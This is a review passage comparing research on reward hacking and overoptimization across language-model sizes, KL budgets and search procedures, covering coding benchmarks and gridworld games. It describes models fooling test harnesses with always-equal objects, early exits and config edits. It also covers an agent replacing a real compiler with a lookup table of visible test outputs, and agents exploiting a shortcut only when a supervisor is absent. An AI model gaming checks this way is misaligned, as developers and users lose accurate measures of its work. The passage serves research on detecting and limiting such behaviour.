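Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model of 12 million parameters, then repeated the comparison with a reward model of 3 billion parameters. They set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing capped the divergence, and recorded the gold reward at each divergence a run reached. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, so the curves also show roughly what gold reward a cap at any given number of nats would have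 produced.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold reward of a larger and a smaller policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had thought the larger one might overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which they interpret as a sign of how much a policy exploits the reward model, was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most clearly with best-of-*n*.

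An equal gap can still mislead a developer who watches only the proxy reward. Suppose the smaller policy's gold reward rises by 1.0 and its proxy reward by 1.6, while the larger policy's gold reward rises by only 0.7. If the gap is 0.6 for both, the larger policy's proxy reward rises by 1.3. Exploitation then accounts for 38% of the smaller policy's apparent improvement and 46% of the larger one's. (These numbers are invented.)

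The larger policy also diverged less from its starting point in the same number of training steps. A developer who limits steps instead of divergence would therefore optimize the larger policy less.

Gao and colleagues hypothesize that increasing a policy's size only makes it model human answers more accurately. They draw on a view of penalized optimization as Bayesian inference, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this view, a larger policy is a more accurate prior and puts no extra pressure on the reward model.

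They warn that two sizes may be too few to reveal a trend, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The gold reward was also a model's score, so an answer that fooled both models would have counted as an improvement, and the experiment could not have detected whether larger policies write such answers more often.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a strong effect of size, and it favored the larger models. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without building a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the policy's own probabilities define the reward:

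$$r(y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

Training then raises this implicit reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and co-authors trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three versions of the training objective and the same seven values of β at every size. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

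At the same β, the 1B model moved much farther from its reference policy than the larger models did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO, an objective that discourages the model from separating the preferred and rejected answers by more than a fixed margin.

The three-output example predicts this direction for a fixed penalty weight when only good behavior becomes more likely. In that example, the weak model moved 4.0 nats and the clean strong model moved 0.7. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model, because the reward is built into the policy. Gao and colleagues had already shown that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

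Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much each model relied on length. For answers the trained models wrote, they calculated how much of the change in the answers' probabilities length alone could explain. Length explained far more of the change for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and it explained more at every model size when the KL budget was smaller. They hypothesize that training relies on simpler features when either the model or the budget is limited.

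A tight budget may therefore leave simple exploits in place while blocking improvements that take more nats to learn. The 2.8B model still overoptimized with a length correction, possibly more than without it.

Using GPT-4 as a judge makes the size comparison less certain. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models and their safety, note that language models used as judges have historically preferred longer answers. If GPT-4 did so here, it overrated the models that relied most on length, and the 1B model's true disadvantage was larger than measured. The trend is also not a fixed property of these models, because when Çağatan and Akgün trained the same three Pythia sizes on the same kind of task with a different objective, the middle-sized model overoptimized worst.

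### Coding tasks with tests that a model can fool

Programming tasks make exploits easier to count, because a program can pass a weak set of tests and fail a thorough one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used such tasks in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* to study what models learn before they start hacking. They trained models on programming-contest problems with GRPO and rewarded them for the share of tests passed in an incomplete test harness. A program could fool the harness by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the tests in this harness but less than 10% of those in the complete one.

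They used the same reward and amount of training for each size of Qwen2.5 and do not describe a KL limit. They also asked the models about a fixed set of example hacks: whether the program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. The last column below gives the share of hacks for which a model answered all three questions clearly.

| Model size | Hacks after training | Hacks the model could explain |
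|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold because frequent hacking appeared only in models that could also explain hacks. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo and Llama 3 families hacked about as often as Qwen, at 45% to 50%.

Part of the rise from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion may come from instruction tuning. The main 14B model was tuned, while the 7B figure equals that of the untuned version. The tuned 7B version scored 74%, so tuning might account for most of the difference. It cannot explain the jump from 10% to 62%, which is far larger than any change from tuning in the three families.

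The threshold also depends on the exploit and the training. Deng and colleagues saw hacking in a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues produced it in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by planting examples. A longer run might also move the threshold, because it gives rare exploits more chances to appear.

In the 14B model's run, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, well before sustained hacking (at least 25% of outputs) began around step 164. It later fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Because honest programs failed about half the time, a hack that worked on every problem offered a large increase in reward.

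A checkpoint that rarely hacks can still be a risky reference policy. Beigi and colleagues took a version of the 14B model that hacked 40% of the time and switched its reward to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, while the original model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate. If a developer used the checkpoint that hacked 3% of the time as the reference policy, returning to 25% would use as little as 0.34 nats of the budget.

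Finished coding agents show the opposite trend with model strength. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Held-out tests combined these features as a real user would. A reference program passed both sets of tests for every task, so the difference between an agent's two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of its work.

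All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Those ranked stronger by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, passed more of the held-out tests, so the gap between their visible and held-out results was smaller. None of the strongest models closed the gap completely.

Most of the failures behind these gaps involved no deliberate cheating. In a database task, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its parts did not share information. It still counts as an exploit, but it takes less skill to write than a working database, so weaker models produce such programs more often. The exploits in Beigi and colleagues' study, by contrast, require the model to work out what a test harness doesn't check.

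Deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, but one came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Asked for a C compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher, just as best-of-*n* selects an exploit whenever it samples one that outscores every legitimate answer.

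The agents' budget was a number of search steps, and the models' weights never changed. Such a budget resembles best-of-*n* more than a KL cap, although most attempts built on earlier ones. More steps did not reliably shrink the gap, and among the worst tenth of runs they often widened it. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

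The comparison between strong and weak models has weaknesses too. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, the leading models' MMLU scores are now close together, so small differences are weak evidence of which model is stronger. The models also ran in different software, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's in their companies' own coding tools and most of the others in an open-source tool called OpenCode. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures, so even a strong model's visible score could greatly overstate how well it had done.

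Developers may also give stronger models longer tasks. The worst gaps in *SpecBench* grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. A stronger model could therefore have a larger gap in use because its tasks are longer, even if its gap on any given task is smaller than a weaker model's.

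### A simple exploit that survived at every size

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all with the same reward, KL penalty weight (0.01) and other settings. They trained the models on games adapted from the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid-based games that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. Each game gives the agent an observed reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designer wanted. They report rewards but not the KL divergence each model reached.

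Before training, models of every size scored near the bottom in all four of Çağatan and Zhao's games, and observed reward did not exceed the hidden score as it did later. The exploits therefore came from optimization. In one game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut costs the agent points only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts it as a violation either way. After training, two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14B model still took the shortcut, and it reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14B, but it is about 15 points at both sizes in these rounded figures.

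In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and should complete laps of a circuit. Models of every size instead learned to step on and off a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. (The 14B runs of these two games stopped before training had fully converged.)

The hidden score for completing laps is about 50, but laps may not earn much more observed reward than the oscillation exploit. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of 24, although the paper estimates that about 50 is possible. If laps and oscillation earn about the same observed reward, optimization does little to favor either, and the outcome depends mainly on which the model tries first. GRPO here compared only four attempts at a time, so a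 strategy the model almost never tried rarely appeared among them.

This agrees with Çağatan and Zhao's conclusion that the models stopped exploring because they were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once. It did not help to give finer-grained credit for individual moves, prompt the models to explore, lengthen the record of past moves, or add a bonus for varied output. A fixed penalty for departing from the starting model is unlikely to help either, since the starting model does not complete laps.

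In Island Navigation, one 14B run did better than the smaller models. The smaller models learned to walk into water because this ended the game and stopped the penalty for each step. The 14B run learned to reach the goal and scored nearly the maximum, but other runs of the same model did not. The observed reward and the hidden score were the same in this game, so the failures came from poor learning, not from exploiting the reward.

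### Why rates across model generations do not isolate strength

Comparing how often successive commercial models cheat is an unreliable way to settle the question, as Ulurmak and Kurban explain. "Reward hacking" covers several behaviors, including exploiting a learned reward model, fitting visible tests, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that researchers should not combine these into one rate.

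METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has reported cases of models using visible tests or cached answers, or manipulating a timer. One of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited test cases in a preliminary evaluation. Readers can inspect the exploits in these reports, but the reported rates are specific to the tasks and the software that ran the model, so they are not estimates of how often such models hack in general.

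Ulurmak and Kurban also list what a safety evaluation must specify before its results can be compared with another's. For exploit rates, the most relevant items are how the behavior is defined, the number of attempts, the judging method, and the model's version, instructions and tool access. If any of these changes between generations, the two rates measure different things.

Çağatan and Zhao's tests of untrained models avoid some of these problems because every model played the same games under the same instructions. The tests included two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. In the Tomato Watering game, an agent can make dry plants look watered. In Sokoban, it can get a box permanently stuck.

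| Game | GPT-4.1-mini: observed, hidden | Gap | GPT-5-mini: observed, hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8, 0.4 | 14.4 | 28.1, 13.4 | 14.7 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7, 3.6 | 7.1 | 13.3, 3.4 | 9.9 |
| Sokoban | 37.4, 28.5 | 8.9 | 41.2, 34.8 | 6.4 |

The newer model earned more observed reward in all three games, but the gap stayed about the same in one, grew in another and shrank in the third. A single "exploit rate" for each generation would have hidden these differences between games.

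The two models differ in more than pretraining, even when the games are identical. Developers keep their training recipes private, but the recipes often include reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. Çağatan and Zhao consider it impossible to isolate the effect of reward optimization in such models. GPT-5-mini also has a setting for how much it computes before each move, and raising it from medium to high increased the model's hidden score in Boat Race from 12.7 to 21.2.

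Two versions of Qwen3 with the same 235 billion parameters scored very differently in Boat Race. The version trained to reason at length had a hidden score of 48.4, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored −9.1. Telling the ordinary version that its goal was to complete laps raised its score to 22.0. This change in wording made a larger difference than the choice of model usually did in the other games.

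Post-training can also raise exploit rates. *SpecBench* cites a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which reinforcement learning increased the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. If a newer model has both better pretraining and more reinforcement learning, either could explain a higher exploit rate.

### A KL penalty that suppressed hacking

Most of these experiments use little or no restraint. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, report that the right kind of restraint can remove hacking almost entirely. They wanted to explain why a behavior learned under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) sometimes spreads to other prompts. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, and that training under a prompt close to this default changes the model's behavior under all of them.

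In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviors, one of them reward hacking, under 15 prompts, producing 120 trained models. The farther a prompt's internal representation was from the default, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

They then added a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated. According to the paper, the models kept the accuracy gains from training.

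By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty gave no better gold reward at a given divergence than early stopping. One possible explanation for the difference is that hacking and accuracy require very different amounts of divergence. Suppose a model starts out hacking once in a million answers and solving 40% of problems. Raising the hack rate to 42% takes at least 5.1 nats per answer, while raising accuracy to 60% can take as little as 0.08. A penalty could then outweigh the reward from hacking and hardly affect accuracy. With a learned reward model, useful changes and exploits may overlap much more, for instance when both involve longer answers.

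If this explanation is right, the penalty may stop working for models that already hack often enough before training. A stronger model that hacks in one of every hundred answers before training needs only 1.3 nats to reach a hacking rate of 42%. The study does not test this, because it varies the prompts and the penalty but does not compare models of increasing strength.

The persona study's other experiments suggest that a model's training history matters too. After a model learned one behavior under the default prompt, behaviors it learned later under other prompts spread more widely. In the most extreme case, the model learned to mention goblins under the default prompt before learning the same habit under other prompts. The habit was then only 4.8 percentage points more common under the training prompt than elsewhere, compared with 63.5 points without the first stage. Developers usually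 post-train commercial models in several stages, so two generations with equally good pretraining could still differ in how far a learned exploit spreads.

### Why the trends disagree

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in the skill their exploits require. Some exploits, such as writing longer summaries or implementing database features separately, take less skill than honest work, and weaker models rely on them more. Rafailov and colleagues and *SpecBench* found that as models improve, good output becomes likelier and displaces these exploits. Other exploits require a model to understand a test harness, which the weakest models can't do, and Beigi and colleagues found that these became common only in larger models. Pan and colleagues' simulated agents, which had no reference policy, similarly switched to some exploits only past a certain size.

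In the grid games, a simple exploit also persisted as models grew. Stepping on and off an arrow takes almost no skill, but completing laps was rare at every size Çağatan and Zhao trained. In terms of the earlier example, *g* stayed too low for a better model to benefit from it.

This account fits the results after the fact, and no study set out to test it. It also leaves Gao and colleagues' result partly unexplained. Their policies may have improved about equally at giving good answers and at finding exploits, or a fivefold difference in size may have been too small to matter. In either case, average scores could hide a change in rare exploits.

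The studies also fixed different quantities. Rafailov and colleagues fixed the penalty weight, which allowed the weakest model to diverge the most. Beigi and colleagues fixed the amount of training, which favors exploits that a model produces often enough to reinforce. *SpecBench* fixed the number of search steps, which rewards whichever program scores highest on the visible tests. The three-output example gave opposite answers for different budgets even with the same two models, so these studies would probably disagree somewhat even if all their models had improved in the same way.

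"Stronger" also meant more parameters in most of the training experiments but a higher MMLU score in *SpecBench*. The larger instruction-tuned models had been through post-training that could itself change how readily they exploit a reward. None of the comparisons varied predictive accuracy alone, the kind of improvement Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns.

### The combination these studies leave untested

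None of these studies counted exploits while training weaker and stronger reference policies against the same flawed reward under the same hard KL cap. Gao and colleagues measured divergence but not how often exploits occurred. Beigi and colleagues counted exploits but set no limit in nats. Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral experiment used a fixed budget in nats but only one base model.

Beigi and colleagues' setup could fill this gap with few changes. A researcher could take models of several sizes, either untuned or all tuned the same way, and estimate how often each writes a correct program and how often it writes a hack. The researcher would then train each model against the same flawed tests, stop at 1, 3 and 10 nats per answer, and use the complete tests to count the hacks. Best-of-*n* sampling from the same starting models would show whether the result depends on the kind of budget.

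The differences could be large enough to detect with a few hundred answers from each trained model, which would distinguish exploit rates as far apart as the 13.5% and 35% in the three-output example. It would be harder to ensure that training comes close to the best policy the cap allows. This matters because an optimizer that uses its nats inefficiently would make every model look safer.

| Study | What varied | Budget | Same reward for every model? | What it measured | Result for stronger models |
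|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Policy size, 1.2B and 6B | None imposed in reinforcement learning; KL divergence recorded | Yes | Gold reward; gap between proxy and gold | Smaller gain, nearly the same peak and gap |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Policy size, 1B to 6.9B | Same seven penalty weights | No, the reward is part of the policy | GPT-4 preference; reliance on length | Less overoptimization and less reliance on length |
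| Beigi and colleagues | Policy size, 1.5B to 14B | Same amount of training, no stated KL limit | Yes | Share of programs that were hacks | More hacking, with a jump between 1.5B and 7B |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Policy size, 1.5B to 14B | Same penalty weight, 0.01 | Yes | Observed reward and hidden score | Exploits persisted at every size |
| Zhao and colleagues, *SpecBench* | Finished models and coding tools | Search steps, no training | Yes | Gap between visible and held-out tests | Smaller gaps, but not zero |
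| Zhao and colleagues, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* | Prompts; KL penalty toward a reference persona | With and without the penalty | Not a comparison of strength | Hack rate and accuracy | Not tested; the penalty cut hacking to at most 0.2% |
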